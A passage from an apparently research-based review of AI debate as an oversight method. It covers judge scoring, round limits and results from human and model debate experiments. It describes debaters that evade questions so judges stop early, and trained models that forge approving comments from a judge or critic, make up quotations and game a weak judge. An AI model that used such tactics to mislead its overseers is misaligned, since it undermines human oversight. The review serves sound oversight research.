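where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who ends at 50% gets −1 before the charge for length. Giving the correct answer 90% earns −0.15, and giving it 10% earns −3.32. A judge gets the best average score by reporting exactly what they believe, and the charge doesn't disturb this, because it is the same whatever probability they report. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their own answer, with no charge for length. The researchers didn't want a debater who expected to lose to gain by losing faster.

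Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. They held 413 sessions, some of them consultancies, in which the single expert got twice the space per round.

| Session | Rounds | Correct verdicts | Bits gained per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 84% | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 74% | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 3.8 | 78% | 0.00 | −1.20 |
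| GPT-4 consultancy | 4.2 | 80% | 0.01 | −1.16 |

A bit is one point on the log₂ scale, so a judge who moved from 50% to certainty in the right answer would gain one bit. Human debate was the only kind of session in which the average round raised the judge's score by more than the per-round penalty. In the other three, the average judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and ending the session. Human debate also took fewer rounds than consultancy, so its higher accuracy didn't come from longer questioning.

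Judges still stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had decided after a single round, and in another 8% the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides. These percentages fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so they represent six debates and two debates. At best, if one more round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, close to the 92.5% that the researchers thought was the most anyone could achieve on these questions. The sample is small, however. The researchers suggest requiring at least two rounds, and another round whenever the judge changes sides.

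One published transcript shows how such a rule would help. The question was why a Russian spy sold small arms to some Cubans. After the opening statements the judge gave the right answer only 30%, having missed that its defender had mentioned the arms. Stopping there would have left the judge with a 70% belief in the wrong answer. Instead, the judge asked the dishonest debater for a full passage from the story, got different quotations, and asked again. The judge's probability for the right answer rose to 60% and then to 99%, partly because the dishonest debater never contested the later evidence.

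These judges had no opinion about the stories beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many had strong beliefs. Debate again beat consultancy on accuracy and calibration, which is how well a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right.

### What another round has to be worth

Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 after working out how it would affect a judge who is 90% sure. Such a judge expects a score of 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = −0.469. At 92%, the expected score is −0.402. This gain of 0.067 exceeds the penalty, and a rise of about one and a half percentage points in confidence would be enough to break even.

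This makes the charge look smaller than it is. A judge can't plan on becoming more confident, because a judge who knew that the next round would raise their confidence should already be more confident. The next round might also lower it. It is better to ask how likely the next round is to settle the question one way or the other. If the judge would otherwise learn nothing from the round, it is worth the charge only if that chance times the judge's remaining uncertainty exceeds 0.05.

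| Confidence now | Confidence that just repays a round | Chance of settling the question that just repays a round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 5% |
| 70% | 74% | 6% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 11% |
| 95% | 96% | 17% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 62% |

Above about 99.4% confidence, even a round that was certain to settle the question wouldn't be worth its penalty. Judges are also overconfident at the top of the scale. When they claimed at least 95% confidence in human debates, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who claims 95% confidence but is right 88% of the time should continue if another round has at least a 9% chance of settling the question, but will continue only if the chance seems to be at least 17%. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges also ended debates early because judging another round takes time and effort, which the scoring formula didn't count.

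A dodge can push the judge to stop. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of the dishonest debater's answer, and a straight reply to the honest debater's question would have a 20% chance of settling things. If the judge expects a straight reply, the round is worth 0.2 × 0.469, or about 0.094. That is more than the 0.05 the judge loses for each round, so the judge continues. The dishonest debater dodges, and the judge learns nothing. If the judge now thinks the next reply is more than 47% likely to be another dodge, the next round is worth less than 0.05, so the judge stops, still 90% sure of the wrong answer.

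The dodge works because the judge treats it as no evidence either way. Suppose instead that the judge knows debaters dodge such questions 10% of the time when they are right and 50% of the time when they are wrong (illustrative figures). One dodge should then lower the judge's confidence that the debater is right from 90% to 64%, and a second should lower it to 26%. Dodging therefore hurts the debater if the judge notices it, but Rogers and Norton's viewers often didn't.

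The protocol can help by waiving the judge's penalty for any round in which the checker flags an evasive answer. Like the original penalty, and for the same reason, this doesn't weaken the judge's incentive to report honestly. The protocol can also keep the judge's probabilities private. In the 2023 study, debaters saw them after every round. This helped an honest debater find out what the judge had misunderstood, but it would also have let a dishonest one see when it was far enough ahead to start stalling. The judge's written questions can show debaters what the judge has misunderstood without revealing the probabilities.

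### Debaters who ought to resign

A debate can end by resignation only if a debater can tell that it is losing. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates between ten language models on policy motions. After each speech, the model that gave it privately bet, from 0 to 100, on its chance of winning. One side wins every debate, so the bets would average 50 if the models judged their chances accurately.

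The debaters' average estimate of their own chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that the opponent was equally capable, the average still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they were told explicitly that their chance was 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

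The closing bets had a standard deviation of about 10, so a bet below 50 was more than three standard deviations below the average. A rule that a debater resigns when it expects to lose would therefore hardly ever have ended a debate.

The exact figures deserve some discount because the models date from early 2025 or before, the motions had no correct answer, and the template for the later speeches made each model write out why it was winning just before it bet. College debaters are overconfident too, with an average confidence of about 65%, though they vary far more. But other studies found similar problems with models' confidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where two models argued about questions of cause and effect, models that defended their answers against criticism were no less confident afterwards. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which tested small open models, between 78.5% and 95.6%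 of all confidence scores were the maximum of 100, and the scores had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. Both studies measured confidence in an answer, not in winning, but a debater deciding whether to resign needs some of the same self-knowledge.

Overconfidence causes a different problem when the debaters have to agree to stop. Michael and colleagues tried this in pilot debates where the judge took no part until the end. Debates often ended too early because the honest debater, who knew the story, thought the case was already obvious. Others became repetitive because neither debater could tell whether its answers had satisfied the judge, and one could bait the other into arguing the same point again.

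When only winning counts, a dishonest debater has no reason to resign, even if it judges its chances perfectly, because it loses nothing by continuing. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, which makes the average result worse but gives some chance of winning. A debater who is behind may gamble on a misleading claim for the same reason. Irving and colleagues suggest a graded score, in which the judge gives Alice any number from −1 to 1 and Bob gets its negative. The 2023 study also used a graded score, but the two debaters' scores didn't add up to zero. They total −2 if the judge ends at 50% and about −3.5 if the judge ends at 90%. People competing on separate leaderboards had little reason to exploit this, but two copies of one model trained on that score could both gain by keeping the judge undecided.

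With an AI judge, a protocol could test whether another statement would shift the judgment instead of relying on the debater's forecast. When a debater wants to continue, it drafts its next statement and a separate copy of the judge reads it. If several drafts in a row fail to shift the copy's judgment, the debate ends. The drafts must stay out of the transcript. Otherwise, a debater could practise on the copy and submit the most effective draft.

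### An end that nobody can predict

If no debater knows which turn is the last, each has to write as though the other may reply. Michael and colleagues give this as the main advantage of debates without a set length. In their study, only the judge knew when the debate would end, though debater B still spoke last in every round after the opening statements. Drawing lots after each round to decide whether to continue has the same effect on the debaters and doesn't leave the decision to the judge.

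Suppose a debate ends with probability 1/5 after every round, which gives five rounds on average. A false claim then goes unanswered one time in five, whenever the debater makes it. With a fixed limit of five rounds, it would always get a reply unless the debater made it in the last turn. But a random end also cuts off honest questions. If a question takes two rounds of dodging before the questioner can use it, the debate ends first 36% of the time, even when the honest debater asks it at the start. A dispute that needs four rounds to narrow gets all four in only 51% of debates.

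A guaranteed number of rounds followed by a random end avoids most of this. With six rounds certain and a 1/3 chance of ending after each round from the sixth on, a debate lasts eight rounds on average. If the debaters take turns, one who asks a question in any of the first four rounds has time to repeat it if the opponent dodges, and neither can be sure that a late lie will go unanswered. The length has to vary from debate to debate, because debaters would learn a constant limit in training even if it were never announced.

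### What silence should mean to the judge

However a debate ends, some points will go unanswered, and the judge needs a rule for scoring them. Prasad and Nguyen followed the custom of competitive debating and warned the models in their prompts that the judge would treat dropped arguments as conceded and discount late replies to early arguments. This punishes evasion, but it also rewards making many claims that are quicker to state than to refute. If a claim takes 10 words and a refutation takes 40, a 100-word turn can hold ten claims that take four turns to refute.

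Irving and colleagues take the opposite view, that a debater need only show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments and can leave the rest unanswered. Without this rule, a debate couldn't follow a single path through the tree of arguments. They worry that judges will find the rule unnatural. If Alice makes one moving point and one weak one, and Bob shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. The rule also penalizes an honest debater for one careless side remark. They therefore suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, and that opponents may attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence.

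Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume, if a debate stopped before the depth limit, that no other claim had an obvious objection that the judge would have accepted. Their rule that one proven lie decides the debate assumes that one debater is perfectly honest, though they knew that neither might be. They argued that if honesty wins under that assumption against every dishonest strategy, the best way to play is to be honest, whatever the judge does when both debaters lie. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect models in training, which may both lie for a long time before either plays well.

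Michael and colleagues dropped these assumptions because real debaters make mistakes. They asked judges only which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Most judges still turned sharply against a debater caught in an obvious lie. The most cautious option they mention is to decide only when one side has proved its case, but then judges can no longer infer that an argument is sound because a capable opponent couldn't refute it.

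That inference is worth keeping when the opponent had a fair chance to reply. Similarly, a claim should count as withdrawn only after a second dodge. If the opponent skipped an argument to attack a weaker one, the skipped argument should count neither way. The judge should ignore any claim first made in the last turn, even if the debate ended at a random point.

### What an instruction can do

Most of these assumptions are written into the judge's or debater's prompt, and the evidence on how well such instructions work is mixed. Prasad and Nguyen got their best result by asking models to think through why the opponent might win. With this request, the models' average confidence rose 3 points over the debate, from 67 to 70, compared with 10 or 11 points without it. Their starting confidence was still 17 points too high. The GPT-4 debaters in the 2023 study were explicitly told not to use the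 same quotation twice, but 35% of the material they quoted was repeated, compared with 3% for the human debaters.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) goes further and trains models with a reward for confidence that matches how often they are right. It also rewards correct answers after discussion, because a model may state its confidence accurately and still ignore the confidence of others. Rewards have limits, though. The human judges stopped early even though their scoring formula rewarded patience, perhaps because they earned the same hourly wage whatever their score, and all they could gain from another round was a better place on a leaderboard.

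Software can enforce several of the rules for ending a debate without prompts or rewards. It can prevent a debate from ending after one round or right after a swing in the judge's probabilities, choose the number of rounds at random, and hide those probabilities. Prompts and rewards are then needed only for what software can't check, such as whether the judge gives an evasive answer the weight it deserves.

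## Choosing a round limit for debaters not trained against the judge

Several teams have run debates of different lengths using language models that had not been trained to persuade the judge. Extra rounds made little difference to accuracy in most of these experiments and lowered it in a few. But untrained debaters seldom evade questions, so the results mainly show how many rounds cooperative debaters need. A limit that must also work against evasive debaters needs to be tested separately.

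### From one round to six

The earliest tests used human debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counter-arguments and got the same result. Michael and colleagues' debates did help judges in 2023, but they also had skilled debaters and let the judge ask questions, so the improvement can't be credited to their greater length alone.

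*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo and ran debates of up to six rounds about stories the judge could not read. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. After the second round, the accuracy of weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo fell significantly, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge held steady. Khan and colleagues infer that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive to model judges as the debate goes on.

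In consultancy, by contrast, judges became more accurate with more rounds because consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing. This may be because the judge questions the consultant after each round. A consultant faces cross-examination only through these extra rounds, whereas a debater faces an opponent from the start.

Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in their main experiments, the fewest that let a debater attack in the second round and defend itself in the third. Three rounds also left room for a human judge to ask two questions. Human judges were equally accurate with and without these questions, and model judges did worse when a model asked questions during the debate.

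Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), extended debate experiments beyond hidden stories to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and images. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but add that trained models might learn to use later rounds to attack what the opponent had just said. They also compared debaters who wrote simultaneously with debaters who took turns, which gives one side an unanswered last word, and again found no significant difference. Their debaters probably weren't saving their best attack for the end, since the last word should then have helped.

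### What the rebuttals added in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports the most detailed test. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. The proposer and critic then write two rounds of rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the problem and the solution throughout.

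Elasky and colleagues compared this with a consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution alone. They also ran a short version of each format with no speeches after the opening. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. They scored judges by macro-F1, which here gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong solutions.

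| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Verdicts that rebuttals changed | Debates in which the critic disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 1 of 120 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 7 of 119 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 36 of 976 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 63 of 982 | 18% |
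| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 132 of 988 | 33% |

Debate beat consultancy on the first three pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The differences on the other two were within the noise. On the first three, the judge's verdict after reading only the critic's opening matched its verdict after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so the opening supplied nearly all of the gain. The rebuttals also raised the price per question from about 2 cents to 6 cents for the larger Qwen pairing, and from 76 cents to $1.55 for the Opus pairing.

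Rebuttals changed the most verdicts with the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. They moved 104 verdicts from rejecting the solution to accepting it and 28 the other way, without making the judge more accurate overall. The proposer's replies seem to have made this judge more likely to accept a solution whether or not it was right.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) extended the team's work to mathematics, and rebuttals again added little. For the smallest Qwen pairing, the score was 0.575 with the full debate and 0.625 with the critic's opening alone. Whether debate appeared to help depended on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a full maths debate, compared with 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.750 after reading only the solution.

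### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings by two conditions.

*The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.* It isn't enough for the debater model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate had no effect. In those two, the critic was about as accurate as a judge who had read only the solution, so it couldn't help the judge.

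*The judge must check what the critic says.* The researchers had Claude Opus review samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself before reaching a correct verdict. In debates, the judges in the three successful pairings did so at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 82% in consultancies to 31% in debates, because it summarised the critic's argument instead of testing it.

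One programming problem asks for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given sum. The proposer's program rejected sums below the number of nodes, but the critic pointed out that the true minimum is higher. With three nodes, the smallest possible sum is 5, but the program accepted 3 and 4. The Qwen judge derived the minimum for itself, tried an input that neither debater had run, and rejected the solution. Without a critic, the same judge re-ran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the solution.

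In a gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this case in its last speech, though it misreported what the program printed. The judge then described a nonexistent line of code that handled zero correctly, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence. A later round did bring out the decisive fact, but this judge couldn't use it.

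The conditions are a sensible check, but the evidence for them comes from only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two. The June post also gives reason to doubt that the successful judges checked as carefully as the review suggests. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop must come from the critic being wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly rubber-stamping a better classifier. If so, the verdicts are only as good as the critic, and the judge is a poor safeguard against a critic that wants to mislead.

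The gain also depends on how well the judge does alone. With a simpler judging prompt, the larger Qwen pairing's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the original prompt but the 122B model as the judge, it fell to 3.3. Debate scores hardly changed in either case, so the gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic.

A commenter on the June post worried that macro-F1 overstates debate's advantage, because consultancy pushes judges towards saying yes and the measure penalises lopsided verdicts. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, and debate still led by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three successful pairings from May.

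### Why these results say little about evasion

The same commenter said that the set-up sounded less like adversarial debate than a "scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial. Their prompts describe a collaborative review that both participants can win if the solution is right and the critic says so. Neither participant has to defend an answer it believes is wrong, and a critic that objects to a correct solution loses. A proposer with a faulty solution has a motive to deny the fault, and the judge's prompt warns about this. But the proposer usually believes its solution, and it hasn't learned from training that a vague reply might work better than a direct one.

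The critic also agreed with the proposer in 67% to 82% of the debates, so both speakers used their rebuttals to confirm the same verdict and had nothing to dodge. The agreement rates of 94% to 99% include these debates. For the Opus pairing, the critic disagreed in about 25 debates and the rebuttals changed seven verdicts. Rebuttals therefore changed at most 28% of the disputed verdicts, which assumes all seven changes came from disputed debates. The same upper bound is 16% for the larger Qwen pairing and 3% for the Gemini pairing.

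Even a skilled evader could have hidden little here, because the judge had the problem and the full solution. If the proposer ignores an objection about an input of zero, the judge can still work through the program with that input. Dodging is more useful when the debater holds evidence that the judge can't see, as in the hidden-story debates. But those debaters weren't practised evaders either. Khan and colleagues report that their models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, and they had to choose questions and adjust prompts to reduce this. They also found that when human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had quoted the wrong passages.

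Rare dodges would also be hard to detect. If a liar dodged successfully in 2% of debates and a further round exposed every dodge, that round would raise accuracy by two points. Elasky and colleagues estimate that their code experiments could reliably detect differences of about three to five points in macro-F1, and the logic experiments had an eighth as many questions.

These experiments show that a second or third round seldom adds information when both debaters say what they know in the first. They don't test whether a liar does better when nobody can ask a follow-up question. An opening-only debate doesn't solve that problem, because it contains no questions. It also gives the proposer no chance to answer a false objection, and critics on the code tasks objected to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of debates.

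### People as judges, and experts who may change their minds

Human judges may use rounds differently from models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, with citations, and every session ran for three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. Judges were right 70.1% of the time across 448 debate sessions and 60.0% of the time across 448 consultancy sessions.

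Most of that gap came from debate helping judges, whose accuracy rose by about seven points over a debate and fell by just over one point over a consultancy. Consultancy did more harm to judges with mainstream views. They started out right about 64% of the time in both formats, and debate raised this to 71% while consultancy lowered it to 56%. The sceptical judges improved with both formats, and the difference between formats was not significant. Across both groups, only half of the judges who started with the correct answer kept it when a consultant argued against it.

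These results support three rounds, or about eleven minutes a session, as a workable length for people. They don't show whether fewer rounds, or even one, would have worked as well, because every session had three rounds and judges recorded their opinions only at the start and the end.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol that lets debaters change their answers. It used graduate-level questions on which two expert models disagreed and exactly one was right. Each expert looks for the point their disagreement depends on, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops as soon as they agree, or after five rounds. In the debate used for comparison, the experts had to hold their positions for all five rounds.

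| Format | Average accuracy of weak judges |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both experts argue separately, without seeing each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Experts may change their minds | 62.1% |

The debate result is worse than it looks because exactly one expert was right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Five rounds of argument between fixed positions therefore did not help these judges choose the right expert, and they did better when they read two separate cases.

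The gain from letting experts change their minds is also limited. A judge who always accepted the better expert's answer in each pair would have scored about 65%, although a designer may not know which expert is better. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer, so the judge was about as accurate as the experts. Sometimes the experts agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Letting experts change their minds beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge tested, but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges.

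Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol assumes neither expert is trying to deceive. In their data, GPT-4o abandoned a right answer in 36% of its recorded decisions and a wrong one in 50%, so a dishonest expert could win many exchanges against a partner like that just by refusing to change its answer. A high limit adds little computation when the experts are honest and rarely reach it. When one of them is dishonest, the extra rounds give it more chances to make the other give in.

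Round counts from groups of models that vote or seek consensus don't carry over to debates with a judge. In Shu (2026), *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, seven models judged whether programs were correct, first separately and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasons. Among the programs that Shu could follow through every round, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. About 80% of the rise still occurred when Shu asked the models to reconsider without seeing one another's verdicts. These results show how fast models stop disagreeing, but a debate needs the two sides to keep disagreeing until the judge has seen the weakest point of each case, so the results are not evidence that one round of questioning is enough.

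### A procedure for choosing the limit

The limit should come from tests on the designer's own task and models, since the best length in these studies varied with the judge.

1. *Check the critic and the judge first.* Collect questions with known answers that resemble the real ones. Compare the critic's verdicts with those of a judge who sees only the proposed answer, then read a sample of the judge's reasoning after a debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit of this kind. If the critic is no better than the judge, or the judge doesn't check its claims, replace one of them before testing lengths.

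2. *Compare lengths that allow different things.* Four rounds against five is rarely informative. If the debaters raise their first questions in the second round, the useful lengths are these:

| What the debate has room for | Rounds if both write at once | Rounds if they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | 1 | 1 |
| A question, its answer, and an argument that uses the answer | 4 | 3 |
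| The same, after one dodge and a repeated question | 6 | 4 |

A dispute that has to narrow through several sub-claims also needs those rounds. The comparison should also include a judge who sees only the proposed answer, because the gpt-oss maths result shows that a weak baseline can make a debate look useful.

3. *Run every length twice.* One set of debates uses the models as they come. In the other, the debater with the wrong answer has instructions to evade, for instance by asking counter-questions, shifting the meaning of a term, or repeating its best point. Instructed evasion is cruder than what training might produce, but it at least puts something in the debates for later rounds to catch.

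4. *Measure more than overall accuracy.* Record how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, since a longer debate can reduce one error and increase the other. Count the verdicts that change between lengths, separately for debates in which the two sides disagree. Count the questions still open at the end. If people are judging, ask for their probability after every round, so that one long debate also shows what they would have decided earlier. Debaters write differently when they expect the debate to end, so a length that looks good in this way still needs a run of its own.

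5. *Use enough questions.* Suppose the same questions appear at both lengths, a share f of the verdicts changes, and the designer wants to detect a net gain of d. A standard approximation, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, requires about 7.8 × f / d² questions. If 6% of verdicts change, detecting a two-point gain takes nearly 1,200 questions and a three-point gain takes about 520. With 120 questions, the smallest gain that would reliably show up is about six points, which would require nearly every changed verdict to be an improvement.

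6. *Compare a round with other uses of the money.* Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict. Three votes were enough to raise accuracy by about four points, while extra rounds raised it by nothing.

The two sets of debates then give two curves of accuracy against length.

| Debaters as they come | Debaters told to evade | What to do |
|---|---|---|
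| Flat | Flat | Use the shortest length tested |
| Flat | Rises, then levels off | Set the limit where it levels off |
| Rises | Rises or flat | Add rounds until both curves are flat or the judge runs out of time |
| Falls | Rises | Keep the longer limit and use a stronger judge, or remove restatements before the judge reads |
| Falls | Falls | Shorten the debate |

A curve counts as flat only if the data rule out a gain large enough to justify another round. A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't meet that standard. If the curve is flat only for cooperative debaters, they said everything useful early, which is a reason to let them finish early rather than lower the limit for everyone.

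## Resetting the limits when debaters are trained to win

Tests with untrained debaters measure how often a model evades, but training can change that rate quickly. Suppose a model dodges questions in 1% of its debates, too rarely for a small test to detect, and usually wins when it does. If each training update then raises the odds of dodging by 10% (an illustrative figure), the model will dodge in about half its debates after 49 updates.

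A trick that fools the judge on one question also tends to work on others. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they cut their training data to a fifth. A model trained on true answers then did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones, but a model trained on a judge's verdicts earned almost as much reward on the new ones. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) finds a related failure in models that train on their own verdicts, since a model's verdict on an answer it is shown doesn't reliably track whether the answer is right.

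### The first gains from training

An early attempt at Anthropic to train debaters did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Copies of a small Llama 3 model argued about stories that the judge couldn't read, each giving two speeches. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve accuracy.

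The judge was just as accurate after debates with one speech per side as after debates with two. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than the model they started from. The trained consultant learned to stall, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Neither format had a rule against repetition, so having an opponent seems to have discouraged it in debate. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported speech looks worse next to a well-supported one.

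### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a much stronger model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. Every problem had a known answer, which the researchers used to measure progress and to train one model for comparison, but not to reward the debaters.

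They compared three formats:

| Format | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Answer | A solution from the proposer |
| Answer and critique | The solution, then a critic's case against it |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal | The same, then the proposer's reply to the critic |

One model played both roles. The judge voted eight times per debate on whether the proposer's final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest, so six votes for the proposer earned it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Rebuttals earned the same reward as solutions. Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. Solutions had no word limit, and both players could reason privately before writing.

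| What the model trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on an answer alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge and training on true answers. The gain was a modest two points, estimated by pooling three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers put the probability that the critic helped at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

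Accuracy after the peak matters more. The unopposed proposer's accuracy fell as it learned to exploit the judge, while accuracy with a critic levelled off. On a real task nobody would have the true answers, so nobody could tell when to stop training before accuracy fell. Training with a critic was somewhat slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

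The unopposed proposer learned to write approving comments as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a pile, one at a time, and a secretary types from the top whenever there is time. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 was always typed next, which gives 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon, and the correct count is 704. The proposer added that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in that format. The judge repeated the reasoning and accepted the answer.

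In setups with a critic, the critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won some votes but seldom a majority. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It ended up behaving the same way whether its prompt told it to attack or to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, because conceding brought almost no reward.

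### When a rebuttal helped

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal added nothing. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. Both this judge's verdicts and the proposer's accuracy held up best with a rebuttal and worst with an answer alone. A proposer trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a critique.

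The weakened judge's critic had learned to make up quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem. A judge that can't work through the mathematics needs someone to contradict such claims, and the proposer can't do so without a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals hardly changed verdicts in debates between untrained models, but left open the possibility that they would matter more after training.

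In one debate with the weakened judge, the problem was to find *x* and *y* when *y* is three quarters of *x* and *x* to the power *y* equals *y* to the power *x*. The proposer solved it correctly. The critic alleged no mistake but asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative in the solution. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the answer. Training may not be the only cause of that critique, because one of the critic's prompts told it to direct the judge's attention in this way if it couldn't find an error.

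With rebuttals, the proposer learned to accuse the critic and to use bold type and capital letters. Still, the judge's verdicts worsened no faster than the standard judge's did with a critique, though they were worse to begin with. Kenton and colleagues suspect that how fast verdicts worsen matters more than how good they are at the start. If so, a designer should prefer a format that keeps verdicts steady, even if they are mediocre, over one where they start well and get worse.

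### Limits on words and limits on rounds

Before the researchers capped the critic's word count, the critic's dominance made the proposer's accuracy collapse. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the critic's advantage in moving second. The critic can tailor its objections to the solution, while the proposer has to anticipate them.

A dominant critic ruins training because the proposer learns from the gap between the vote shares of right and wrong solutions. Suppose right solutions win 60% of the votes and wrong ones 20%, a gap of 40 points. If the critic improves until right solutions win 2% and wrong ones 0%, the gap shrinks to 2 points, which is easily hidden by noise in the judge's votes.

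Every one of these debates had a single critique, so a round limit could not have prevented the collapse. Limits on words and on rounds address different problems:

| | Limit on words per turn | Limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Winning through sheer volume | Holding out by repeating or dodging |
| What it leaves open | A short bluff that nobody gets to answer | A long turn with more claims than anyone can refute |
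| Cost if too tight | The critic can't explain a subtle error | Nobody has time to answer a bluff or repeat a question |

All three word limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer stayed accurate. The researchers did not test limits above 150 words, so the limit at which debates break down is unknown and probably depends on the judge.

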